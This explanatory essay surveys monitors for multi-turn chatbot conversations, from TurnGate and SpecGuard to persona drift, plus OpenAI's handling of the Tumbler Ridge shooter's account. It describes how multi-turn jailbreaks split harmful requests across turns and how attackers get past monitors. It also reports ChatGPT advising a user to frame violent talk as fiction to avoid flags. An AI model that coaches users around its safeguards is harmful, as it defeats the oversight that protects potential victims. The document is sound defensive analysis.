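A monitor that learns from whole conversations can end up measuring their length. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) found an example of this in *PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore. They generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models and tried to predict which would succeed. They converted every message into a list of numbers, treated each conversation's lists as points on a path, and measured the path's shape, including its total length, how direct it was and how often it doubled back.

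The first predictions were almost perfect, but the classifier could make them from the length of the conversation alone. The AUROC was 0.991, which means that a randomly chosen successful attack had a 99.1% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing would give 0.5. Successful attacks were usually shorter because the attack software stopped as soon as an attack succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, and otherwise continued to a limit of eight turns. Removing the number of turns from the classifier's inputs made no difference, because a path with more points is also longer, and the classifier used the path length instead.

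Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only the conversations with at least six turns and cut each to six. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. They estimate that length had accounted for about 95% of the classifier's ability to separate the two groups, on the simplifying assumption that length and shape contribute independently and follow bell curves. The estimate is also rough because the six-turn test includes only unusually slow successes, which may be harder to tell from failures. Every failed attack lasted eight turns and stayed in the test, but only about 640 of some 5,200 successful ones lasted at least six.

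The remaining signal appears early. The classifier's AUROC was still 0.61 with only the first two turns, while Llama Guard 4, which looks for harmful content, was at chance with the first four. But the signal is far too weak to act on alone. Even with all six turns, the classifier was wrong about 70% of the time when it predicted that an attack would succeed.

The study compares successful attacks with failed ones, so it doesn't measure how well path shapes separate attacks from harmless chats. The same error could easily occur in that comparison. If the attacks in a training set run for ten turns and the harmless chats for three, a classifier can do well by flagging long conversations, and once deployed it will flag people with long-running stories. A running total has a similar risk because every extra turn is another chance to cross the threshold.

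Length may also explain part of a finding by Hu and colleagues, whose detector gave late messages more weight in jailbreaks than in harmless conversations, up to 16 times as much at the 21st message. They interpret this as a learned sensitivity to escalation. But the detector can't give any weight to a 21st message in a conversation that ends after eight, so the ratio would also rise if the jailbreaks were longer. Their long hard negatives should limit the problem. For a more direct check, Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results both with and without equalizing conversation lengths.

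### Drift away from the default persona

A monitor can also track the chatbot's persona from turn to turn. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which a Llama model, talking to a copy of itself, drifted significantly from its assigned persona within eight rounds. An operator with access to the model's activations can try to measure this drift directly.

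In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed a direction in the activations of each of three open-weight models, which they call the Assistant Axis. They had each model answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a pirate. They averaged the activations for each character, and also those from when the model answered as itself. The axis is the model's own average minus the average of the characters. A reply's position along it is a weighted sum of the reply's activations, like the score from a linear probe, but the weights come from comparing personas rather than from examples labelled harmful or harmless.

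The researchers then followed the models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to their default persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted when the simulated user discussed emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed them about their own nature. Requests to write in a particular voice also caused drift, which is a reason for caution in using this measure on role-play.

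A running total may not work well for this kind of drift. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The persona seems to depend more on the latest message than on its earlier position, although that message also depends on the conversation so far.

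To test whether drift leads to harm, Lu and colleagues gave the models many different personas in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next. A model's position on the axis after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation. Models near the default end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended heavily on the character. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the default persona, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

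A position near the default is therefore fairly good evidence that a chatbot is behaving safely. Distance from the default is poor evidence of danger, because a chatbot in role-play will usually be far from it simply because the user asked for a character. An alarm based on distance alone would go off when Marta first spoke.

The direction of the drift could be more informative. Lu and colleagues based their method on one for measuring single traits from *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen and colleagues. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the earlier method. An automated procedure takes a plain-language description of a trait and produces replies that show the trait and replies that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. An operator could use such a vector to track, for instance, whether a character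 is becoming more manipulative, which might distinguish the demon from the angel.

A fictional manipulator would presumably score high on that trait from the start, so the monitor would also need a suitable baseline, such as Marta's own first few turns instead of the default assistant. CUSUM should detect a steady rise from that baseline well, provided the rise shows up in the average and doesn't just follow each new message.

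Lu and colleagues also used their axis to hold a model in place. If *h* is the model's activations, *v* the axis and *τ* the lowest position allowed, the system replaces *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position. Above *τ* nothing changes, and below it the system adds just enough of the axis to bring the position back to *τ*. On two of the models, this cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. The jailbreaks had worked 65 to 89% of the time across the three models, so a cut of that size would still leave about a quarter to a third of them successful. None of the tests measured role-play, and a chatbot that can't move far from its default persona would probably make a dull Marta.

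## Deciding when to step in and what to do

A monitor that correctly recognizes the heist as a burglary plan can still act so early that it spoils honest novelists' stories, or too late to withhold Marta's list. Recall doesn't measure this timing, because it counts a harmful conversation as caught no matter which turn the monitor flags.

### Defining the closure turn

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, treat timing as a problem of its own. Their monitor, TurnGate, reads each reply after the chatbot has written it but before the user receives it. At turn *t* its input is

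*x*ₜ = (*q*₁, *r*₁, …, *q*ₜ₋₁, *r*ₜ₋₁, *q*ₜ, *r̃*ₜ)

where each *q* is a user message, each *r* is a reply the user has already received, and *r̃*ₜ is the unsent reply. TurnGate then passes or blocks that reply. In the study, a block replaces the reply with a refusal and ends the conversation.

Let *g* be the user's harmful goal. Suff(*x*ₜ, *g*) is 1 if the information in *x*ₜ is enough for a capable person to achieve *g*, and 0 if it isn't. The closure turn is

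*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which Suff(*x*ₜ, *g*) = 1

If no turn meets the condition, *t*\* is ∞, as in harmless conversations and attacks that never get enough information. In the heist, *t*\* is 6. It would have been 5 if Marta had explained a working method in the fifth turn, even with the same user messages.

The definition refers to the user's goal, but TurnGate isn't given that goal and has to judge from the dialogue alone. The definition also depends on who is asking. A professional burglar might need only one detail from Marta, while a beginner would need the whole list. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their closure labels as estimates.

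### Rewarding a block at the right turn

The training objective gives a value to each way a conversation can end. Here *η* is the turn at which the monitor blocks.

| Conversation | What the monitor does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Never blocks | +*u*_ben |
| Harmless | Blocks at any turn | −*c*_fp |
| Harmful | Blocks at the closure turn | +*u*_hit |
| Harmful | Blocks earlier | −*c*_early × (1 − *φ*) |
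| Harmful | Blocks later or never | −*c*_miss |

The term *φ* reduces the penalty for an early block the closer it comes to the closure turn. In one version *φ* = *η*/*t*\*, so a block at the third turn of the heist gets a credit of 3/6, or 0.5. Another version squares the ratio, which gives 0.25, and the strictest gives no credit for any early block. Whoever sets the constants also decides how many spoiled stories count as being as bad as one delivered burglary plan.

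To train on this objective, Shen and colleagues generated conversations with the closure turn marked. They used an automated attacker that pursued a harmful goal through innocent-looking questions and returned to an earlier point in the dialogue when one line of questioning failed. After every reply, a judging model checked whether the dialogue contained enough information to achieve the goal. The attack stopped the first time the dialogue did, and that turn became *t*\*. A second model then checked that the information was sufficient at that turn but not one turn earlier.

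The researchers generated 8,000 dialogues from 400 harmful goals, 20 for each goal, with half the goals in chemistry and half in cybersecurity. They generated another 8,000 from 400 harmless questions that share much of the same technical vocabulary. One of these harmless dialogues is about the sociology of drug trafficking and moves from community dynamics to gaps in border enforcement. It gets more specific with each turn, as an attack would, but never contains enough information to help a trafficker.

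TurnGate itself is a version of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model. It first learns from dialogues cut into separate turns, with "block" as the right answer at the closure turn and "pass" everywhere else. Turns at which a mistake is more costly count for more. A second stage uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward, in which each decision also gets some credit for what happens later:

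*Â*ₜ = *R̂*ₜ + *γλ* *Â*ₜ₊₁

*R̂*ₜ is the scaled reward at turn *t*, and the constants *γ* and *λ* control how quickly the credit fades. The reward for blocking the sixth turn of the heist therefore also counts, at a discount, towards the decision to let the third turn pass.

### How often TurnGate picks the right turn

Shen and colleagues compared TurnGate with other monitors on dialogues whose goals were held out of training. The recorded attacks end at the closure turn, so a miss here means the monitor never blocked.

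| Monitor | Harmless dialogues passed | Blocked at the closure turn | Blocked early | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 84.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on whole-dialogue labels | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.2, reading user messages only | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading the dialogue and the unsent reply | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
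| Qwen3Guard 8B | 86.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

TurnGate stopped 82.3% of the attacks before the user had enough information, but only half of those blocks came at the right turn. Judging by the scores, its early blocks came a little less than halfway to the closure turn on average. Reinforcement learning cut misses by about 20 percentage points, and roughly two thirds of that gain came from early blocks rather than exact ones. The training therefore seems to have done more to increase blocking than to improve its timing.

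An early block does no harm if the user is an attacker, but it interrupts people whose harmless conversations begin in the same way. TurnGate interrupted 16.6% of the harmless dialogues. These were deliberately difficult, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be much lower, though crime fiction may be closer to the difficult cases.

The third row shows the value of marking the closure turn. When trained with only a label for the whole dialogue, the same model blocked most attacks early but also blocked 39% of harmless dialogues.

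The researchers also let the automated attacker go back and try another route each time TurnGate blocked it. The attacker succeeded for 26% of goals with one round of five attempts. After five rounds its success rate was just under 68%, compared with about 77% against the next best monitor the researchers name. A persistent attacker would therefore succeed for about two in three goals, at least if the service took no action over repeated blocks.

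A monitor for burglary would probably need its own training data. TurnGate missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks when trained only on chemistry, compared with 20.8% when trained on cybersecurity. When trained on cybersecurity and tested on chemistry, it missed 41.2% of attacks and passed only 73.9% of harmless dialogues. Neither set of dialogues is role-play, so the results don't show whether TurnGate could follow a plan through characters and scenes.

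### Why user messages aren't enough

A monitor that reads only the user's messages can't reliably locate the closure turn, because that turn depends on what the chatbot reveals. Suppose two users send the same six messages about the heist. One gets Marta's list, so that conversation closes at turn six. The other gets a scene in which Marta refuses to write anything down, and that conversation never closes. A monitor without the replies would have to treat both the same way.

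In one test dialogue, the attacker wanted a website that steals cryptocurrency. The attacker first asked how to secure transactions, then asked a narrower technical question that mentioned phishing, and finally asked how to use the answers on a phishing site. TurnGate blocked the third turn. GPT-5.2, which read only the attacker's messages, blocked the second, although the chatbot's answer there was still defensive.

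Access to the replies doesn't guarantee a good decision, though. In the table, GPT-5.2 missed 78.7% of attacks when it had the replies and 41.2% when it didn't. The instructions also differed. The researchers asked whether the current exchange produced harmful content when the model had the replies, and whether the user's requests together served a malicious purpose when it didn't. The second question is much better suited to catching a request that has been split up. Shen and colleagues didn't compare TurnGate with a version trained without the replies, so the study doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from reading them.

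Checking a reply only once it is finished also makes the user wait, although TurnGate's own decision adds little to the delay. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that avoids this wait by reading the chatbot's internal activations and predicting whether harmful text is about to begin. It added 2.34% to the average response time in a test on 63 harmful prompts. Those were not long conversations, so it's unclear how well the monitor would anticipate a list that looks harmful only when read with earlier turns.

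### Written rules instead of a trained monitor

It is hard to tell why a trained monitor blocked the sixth turn and not the fifth. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built from written rules, that records the reason for every alarm. The system reduces each exchange to a set of 15 possible facts, and the rules refer only to those facts.

| Source | Facts |
|---|---|
| User's message | States a harmful objective; asks for steps or parameters; uses an evasion tactic, such as a persona; asks to continue or reuse earlier content; becomes more specific or committed; refers back to an earlier objective |
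| Chatbot's reply | Has substantive content; gives procedural detail; names a specific method; enables action, for example through a workaround; contains harmful material tailored to a target; gives partial help; effectively refuses |
| History | The conversation concerns a harmful objective; an earlier turn established the objective |

None of these facts is a verdict such as "unsafe reply". Ten rules describe the forbidden combinations, four within one turn and six across two consecutive turns. Every rule requires substantive help from the chatbot, so a harmful request that gets a refusal doesn't set off an alarm. Most of the rules use the same test for the reply:

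*Q* = substantive content ∧ (procedural detail ∨ specific method ∨ enables action ∨ targeted content) ∧ ¬ effective refusal

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". One of the two-turn rules is

**F**(harmful objective ∧ **X**(continuation ∧ *Q*))

**F** means "at some turn" and **X** means "at the next turn". The rule matches if the user states a harmful objective and, in the next turn, asks to continue and gets detailed help.

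The software turns this rule into an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of a few states, in this case searching, pending or violation. The table shows its state in each of the last three turns of the heist, assuming the user's fifth message asks how Marta would get past the real alarm.

| Turn | Facts that matter to this rule | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | Searching |
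| 5 | Harmful objective; substantive content, but no detail | Pending |
| 6 | Continuation; substantive content; procedural detail; no refusal | Violation |

SpecGuard would withhold the sixth reply, the same one TurnGate should block. If Marta had answered with another atmospheric scene, *Q* would be false and the automaton would return to searching. It would also return to searching if the user had changed the subject for one turn, so other rules use the history facts to connect a later request with an earlier objective.

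The record of an alarm lists the rule, the turns, the facts and the text that supported those facts. Another program can rerun the rule to check that it gives the same result. In a test on 5,000 random sequences of facts, all 1,652 records passed this check. A human reviewer could therefore see exactly what triggered an alarm, whereas a language model's written reasoning for its own decision doesn't show exactly what led to it.

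But the check doesn't establish that the facts are right. The rules work on the output of 52 hand-written text matchers, which look for things like numbered steps, quantities and words from a risky subject. To record one kind of detailed help, SpecGuard requires a subject word, signs of a procedure and a specific parameter or piece of code within the same short stretch of text. Marta's list names neither the shop nor the alarm, so the system might fail to record its steps as harmful detail. Fiction could also cause false positives. Li and colleagues' published mapping counts a request for a harmful scene as evidence that the user both has a harmful objective and wants practical steps. The verdict on someone writing a crime scene would then depend entirely on how the system classified the reply.

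The researchers tested SpecGuard on 10,075 dialogues. The last two columns of the table show whichever of four existing guard models had the highest recall on each set.

| Test set | SpecGuard recall | SpecGuard false-positive rate | Guard model recall | Guard model false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% | 62.7% | 3.0% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% | 48.8% | 0.9% |
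| SafeMTData | 90.7% | 3.6% | 58.3% | 6.5% |

The gap is partly due to the set-up, because the guard models judged each exchange separately, without the conversation history. The effect of adding the six two-turn rules to the other four is a better measure of the history's value. On the English set, the six rules caught 172 more harmful dialogues and raised 14 more false alarms.

Recall also means something different on the third set, which counts every attack as harmful even if the chatbot refused at the end. None of the sets tests long fiction, and Li and colleagues didn't test an attacker who had read the rules, although they acknowledge that published rules could help people evade them. Results this high from hand-written text patterns also need independent confirmation. The system's clearest advantages are its records and its speed, which averaged 13.8 milliseconds per turn on an ordinary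 processor.

### What the system can do besides block

TurnGate can only pass or block, but an operator has other options. These differ in how much they disrupt harmless story-writing and how much they hinder harmful use.

| Action | Cost to someone writing fiction | What someone planning a crime can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in part | A vaguer scene, often with no real loss | Keep asking for the missing detail |
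| Ask about the purpose | A brief interruption | Lie |
| Step out of character | The scene breaks off, but can resume | Return to the story and try again |
| Withhold the reply | One lost reply | Rephrase the request |
| Move to a stricter model | More cautious writing for the rest of the chat | Keep trying, with less chance of success |
| End the chat | Loss of the story's thread | Open a new chat |
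| Suspend the account | Loss of every conversation, harmless ones included | Open another account |

Companies already use several of these interventions. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards can withhold a reply partway through. OpenAI's rules also call for partial answers to some requests, and its reviewers can ban accounts. ChatGPT for Teens resembles switching to a stricter model, but it is triggered by the user's age rather than by anything in the conversation.

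A partial answer works for most heist stories, because a film-level description of the alarm is enough for a novelist's scene but very little use to a burglar. Stepping out of character helps with drift but not with a wrapper, because the user could still get the list in the chatbot's own voice.

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, trained a monitor, TrajSafe, to choose among such responses. Before each reply, it can stay silent or give the chatbot an instruction, for example to ask about the user's purpose, leave out some content, steer towards a safer goal or refuse. Half of its training reward depends on how harmless the finished conversation is. The other half depends on how sparingly it intervened. In a harmful conversation, one or two interventions earn full credit, each further one costs 0.3, and none at all earns nothing.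 In a harmless conversation of *T* turns with *n* interventions, the credit is

1 if *n* = 0, and otherwise 0.3 × (*T* − *n*)/*T*

One needless question in a six-turn story therefore lowers this part of the reward from 1 to 0.25. Guo and colleagues report that TrajSafe made conversations significantly less harmful while rarely causing needless refusals. TrajSafe acts before the chatbot writes its reply, so it can make a list like Marta's less likely but can't withhold one once it's written. Asking about the user's purpose would also conflict with OpenAI's rules if the model's refusal depended on the answer.

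Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *StepSafe* how the best action can change as harm gets closer. They train a monitor for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, to choose before each action whether to continue, ask or stop. They mark the step where the risk first becomes visible and the last step where anyone can still prevent the harm. The table applies their scores to the heist, assuming the risk becomes visible at the fourth turn.

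| Turns | Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | No visible risk | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4–5 | Risk visible, a question may still help | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 6 | Last chance to prevent harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

TurnGate's training rewards the monitor for letting the fourth and fifth turns pass, while this scheme penalizes it. The two schemes agree again at the sixth turn. The difference matters for fiction, because asking at the fourth turn is correct here only if the story later becomes a plan. The same question would score −1 in a harmless conversation, and the monitor can't yet distinguish the two kinds of conversation at that point. Gu and colleagues try to teach the distinction by pairing harmful examples with harmless ones that differ in a single detail, such as a permission or a recipient.

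For role-play, it seems sensible to match the action to the strength of the evidence. At the fourth turn, the chatbot could keep the alarm vague and let the story continue. At the sixth, the user wants the steps themselves, so a vague answer won't work and the system has to withhold them. It doesn't have to end the chat, so a novelist could carry on with the next chapter.

### Refusing one user and protecting another

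The right response sometimes depends on whether the user is causing a harm or suffering it. *HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) studies conversations about manipulation in relationships. A chatbot should refuse to help a user who wants to make a partner keep secrets, but it should help a user whose partner is demanding secrecy to recognize the pressure and find support, even though the two conversations may use many of the same words.

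The researchers wrote 1,000 five-turn dialogues, half from the manipulator's side and half from the victim's. Their system, HRGuard, can check the user's messages before the chatbot answers, the chatbot's reply afterwards, or both. It keeps a running score in which older evidence gradually counts for less. When the score gets too high, HRGuard gives a fixed refusal and ends the conversation. The table shows averages over eight chatbots.

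| Safeguard | Manipulators who got harmful help | Victims who got protective help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 86.3% |
| General safety instruction | 52.9% | 92.9% |
| Check before the reply | 13.0% | 85.8% |
| Check after the reply | 10.1% | 85.9% |
| Both checks | 0.0% | 86.1% |
| General instruction and check after the reply | 4.1% | 92.1% |

The checks nearly eliminate help for manipulators, but they don't make the chatbot better at helping victims. The general safety instruction does, so the combination in the last row may be best for a service with both goals.

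The victims' figures also depend on information that no real service has. HRGuard was given each user's side and skipped the victims' conversations. Without that information, in tests on two chatbots, it wrongly blocked 7.6% of victims on one and 5.2% on the other. This seems more serious than the modest loss Tan and colleagues call it, because a person asking for help with a controlling partner would get a refusal and a closed conversation, which is worse than losing a scene from a novel.

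The rates of harmful help in the table are less certain than they look, because GPT-4o-mini judged the conversations and other models gave different rates. GPT-4o-mini rated 41% of the unprotected conversations harmful, counting both sides together, while a DeepSeek model rated 35% harmful and a Qwen model 9%. All three found much less harm when HRGuard checked the replies. A fourth judge, a small Llama model, rated several of the protected versions as more harmful than the unprotected ones, apparently because it often mistook refusals for help.

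HRGuard also tends to act early. When it checked replies, its first block came around the second of five turns on average, although the manipulators' requests become most practical in the last two. Some of those blocks would probably be premature by the standard Shen and colleagues use for TurnGate.

Role-play makes it harder to tell which side the user is on. A woman preparing to confront a controlling former partner might ask the chatbot to play him so that she can practise saying no. The chatbot's lines would be manipulative because she asked for them, and a refusal would end the practice. The chatbot might protect her better by staying in character and offering advice after the scene.

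## Human review, linked accounts and referral to the police

A monitor can withhold Marta's list within seconds, but it can't determine whether the user means to rob the shop on Saturday. A company needs staff who can read more of the account's history to judge that, and who can close the account and, in serious cases, call the police. OpenAI has published an outline of how its staff do this. It did so two months after a mass shooting in Canada by a user it had banned without telling the police. That case has since led to dozens of lawsuits.

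### What reviewers decide

In its April 2026 statement, OpenAI lists several sources of flags besides classifiers and reasoning models, including blocklists of known terms and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known harmful ones. Neither helps much with role-play, because the user and the chatbot write new text each time.

Reviewers then ask whether the activity broke OpenAI's rules and whether the user may go on to commit violence. The two answers can differ. The table applies both questions to three invented cases, and the verdicts are guesses at how OpenAI's staff would decide.

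| Case | Did the user break the rules? | Might the user commit violence? |
|---|---|---|
| The user, playing a duke, announces that he will kill his rival at dawn | No | No |
| Marta's user asks for the short list for Saturday | Yes | Unclear, since a burglar may hope to meet nobody |
| A user drops the story and writes that he will hurt a named neighbour tonight | Yes | Yes |

When reviewers find an offence serious enough for a ban, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal, so a novelist could explain the purpose of a scene.

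Staff investigate a small share of cases more deeply, using structured criteria to assess the overall risk. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people. Marta's user might well not meet that threshold, because the plan puts a shop's stock at risk more than anyone's life. The user would probably be banned, but would still know which shop and which alarm to look for.

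OpenAI's statement has no figures on how many flags its staff read, how long a review takes or how often appeals succeed. Without these figures, outsiders can't judge how well reviewers distinguish violent fiction from real plans for violence.

### Notes that link one chat to the next

A monitor that reads one conversation at a time can't connect a heist novel written on Monday with a request for Marta's list in a new chat on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a way to carry some information between chats. A model trained for safety reasoning writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier chats that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. ChatGPT uses a note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. It may then try to calm the user, leave out details or refuse.

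OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, but it doesn't say how long. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much earlier context to include and how long ChatGPT should use the note. Deleting notes early protects people who once had a bad week, but a plan that develops over many months could outlast the notes.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations that imitate high-risk situations and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. The table shows the reported improvements.

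| Test | Harm to others | Suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 16% | 50% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 52% | 39% |

These are internal tests on deliberately difficult cases, and OpenAI gives the gains without the starting rates. The 52% gain on harm-to-others tests that ran across several chats still limits how high the old rate could have been. If the gain is relative, the old rate was at most about 66%, because 66% multiplied by 1.52 is 100%. If it means 52 percentage points, the old rate was at most 48%. Either way, the earlier version failed to give the intended response in at least a third of these tests. The new rate could be anywhere from slightly better than the old one to nearly perfect.

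The gains also reflect changes to ChatGPT's training and policies, so they don't measure the effect of the notes alone. The test closest to a violent role-play that turns into a plan is the one for harm to others within a single long chat. The notes matter least there, and the improvement was only 16%.

OpenAI also scored the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. For fiction writers, the most damaging error would be a note that left out the story. If Monday's note recorded that the user wanted to harm a shopkeeper but didn't mention the novel, ChatGPT could treat a harmless question on Thursday as part of an attack. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes, but it tested this on everyday chats, which probably include little crime fiction.

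So far the notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI may extend the method to biology and cybersecurity, but it doesn't mention ordinary crimes such as burglary, so the notes probably wouldn't link Thursday's list to Monday's novel.

### The ban in June 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. According to Mother Jones (2026), the user had written extensively about scenarios involving gun violence, and a group of employees debated whether to notify the police. The company's leaders decided that the case didn't meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

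On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students, an educational assistant and herself. Police said about 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, after the attack, according to Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

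Later that month O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. She wrote that reviewers had not identified credible and imminent planning from what they could see in June 2025. Under its newer criteria, OpenAI would refer the same account to the police.

The old threshold required a threat to be both credible, meaning the user seems willing and able to carry it out, and imminent, meaning it is likely to happen soon. The attack came eight months after the ban, so reviewers could have been right in June that no attack was imminent and still have failed to report a future killer. Waiting for a threat to become imminent makes sense only if someone keeps monitoring the user, and the ban closed the account that OpenAI would have monitored.

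The new criteria keep both conditions but apply them more flexibly. Reviewers can now treat a risk as imminent even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack in the chat. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The change seems sensible partly because those three details do little to distinguish plans from fiction. Thrillers usually include them, and someone planning a real attack may leave them out. But when these details are missing, reviewers have to rely more on their impression of the user, and they could easily misjudge someone who is angry or ill.

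O'Leary writes that OpenAI began refining its criteria with outside experts "several months" before her letter, which means before the shooting. She doesn't mention reviewing accounts OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. If the new criteria were ready in time, a review might have led OpenAI to refer this account before February.

In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the town in its local newspaper. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities, as Fortune (2026) reports.

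### The second account

OpenAI had a system for recognizing people who open a new account after a ban, but it missed the shooter's second account. The company found that account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police. O'Leary promised to strengthen the system and prioritize the highest-risk offenders. OpenAI will also periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.

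Better detection of returning users would hurt people whom OpenAI bans by mistake. At present, a novelist who loses an account over a misread story might open another. If OpenAI blocked the new account too, the novelist could regain access only through an appeal.

Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes chats from June 2025 to February 2026, which the magazine's reporter examined and discussed with unnamed sources. The user repeatedly asked about building and using firearms. She also talked about explosives and suicide, and had ChatGPT write fantasies about mass shootings. The magazine reports that ChatGPT had advised her to avoid another flag by presenting violent talk as fictional or hypothetical. ChatGPT sometimes refused a request and then answered when she tried again.

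OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's questions. Global News' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* notes that an earlier article in the series didn't describe its sources, so some caution is reasonable. A December court ruling supports part of the story. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the judge allowed redactions for chats involving "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making weapons.

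These accounts don't establish that the chats were role-play. ChatGPT can write a violent fantasy or answer a hypothetical question without either side speaking as a character. The case still matters for role-play, because a reviewer of any violent fiction has the same problem of deciding whether the person who asked for it intends real violence.

A violent story on its own could be dark fiction, and a question about a gun part could come from a hobbyist. A reviewer who found both in one account, along with repeated attempts to get past refusals, would have much more reason to worry, and more still if they knew about the earlier ban. This is a good argument for monitoring accounts as well as conversations, but it is made with hindsight. Many people presumably own guns and write violent stories without hurting anyone, and their accounts might look similar.

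The account may also have held only part of the evidence. In October 2026, the FBI arrested a person in Washington State for allegedly conspiring with the shooter on the messaging platform Discord. The accused has pleaded not guilty, and the court documents don't mention ChatGPT. According to the complaint, the two talked online every day and discussed weapons and possible targets. If that is true, OpenAI and Discord each held records that would have made the other's more alarming, but neither company had access to the other's records.

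### Lawsuits and inquiries

On 29 April 2026, Michigan Public (2026) reported the first lawsuits over the shooting. One complaint, on behalf of a badly injured 12-year-old, claims that OpenAI's safety team urged managers to notify the authorities, but the company's leaders chose to deactivate the account instead. Chiang (2026) reported that 30 more plaintiffs, including teachers and students from the school, joined the seven earlier ones in September. The province of British Columbia also sued.

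The plaintiffs' claims place the failure after the first human review. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the injured child's lawsuit alleges OpenAI's software had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) adds the claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. If a court accepts both claims, detection and first review worked, and a more accurate classifier would not have changed the outcome.

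OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes the company's argument that the shooting raises questions about the province's policing, mental health care, gun laws and schools. David Eby, then the premier, had already accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation.

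In November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits it then faced. Infobae summarizes three of its arguments:

- The First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, covers conversations with chatbots.
- OpenAI had no duty to warn the police, because the duty that one plaintiff relies on applies to licensed psychotherapists, and neither the company nor ChatGPT is one.
- ChatGPT is a changing online service and not a product, so the law on defective products doesn't apply.

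OpenAI also relied on the account's usage record. Activity fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, and none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. That absence would have mattered under a test based on whether the user named a target, but it matters less now that OpenAI has told the Canadian government that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing one. The fall in activity is also ambiguous, since a user may write less after losing interest or while planning elsewhere.

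Outsiders may soon be able to check some of these claims. OpenAI wanted the chat logs to stay sealed, partly to protect the RCMP's investigation. The province and the school district replied that this would hide more than 4,000 pages containing over 29,000 messages. (OpenAI's figure of 10,000 may cover something narrower, such as only the user's messages.) On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the logs released with narrow redactions. CityNews reports that she noted neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. She had also scheduled a hearing for 17 December on moving the cases to Canada.

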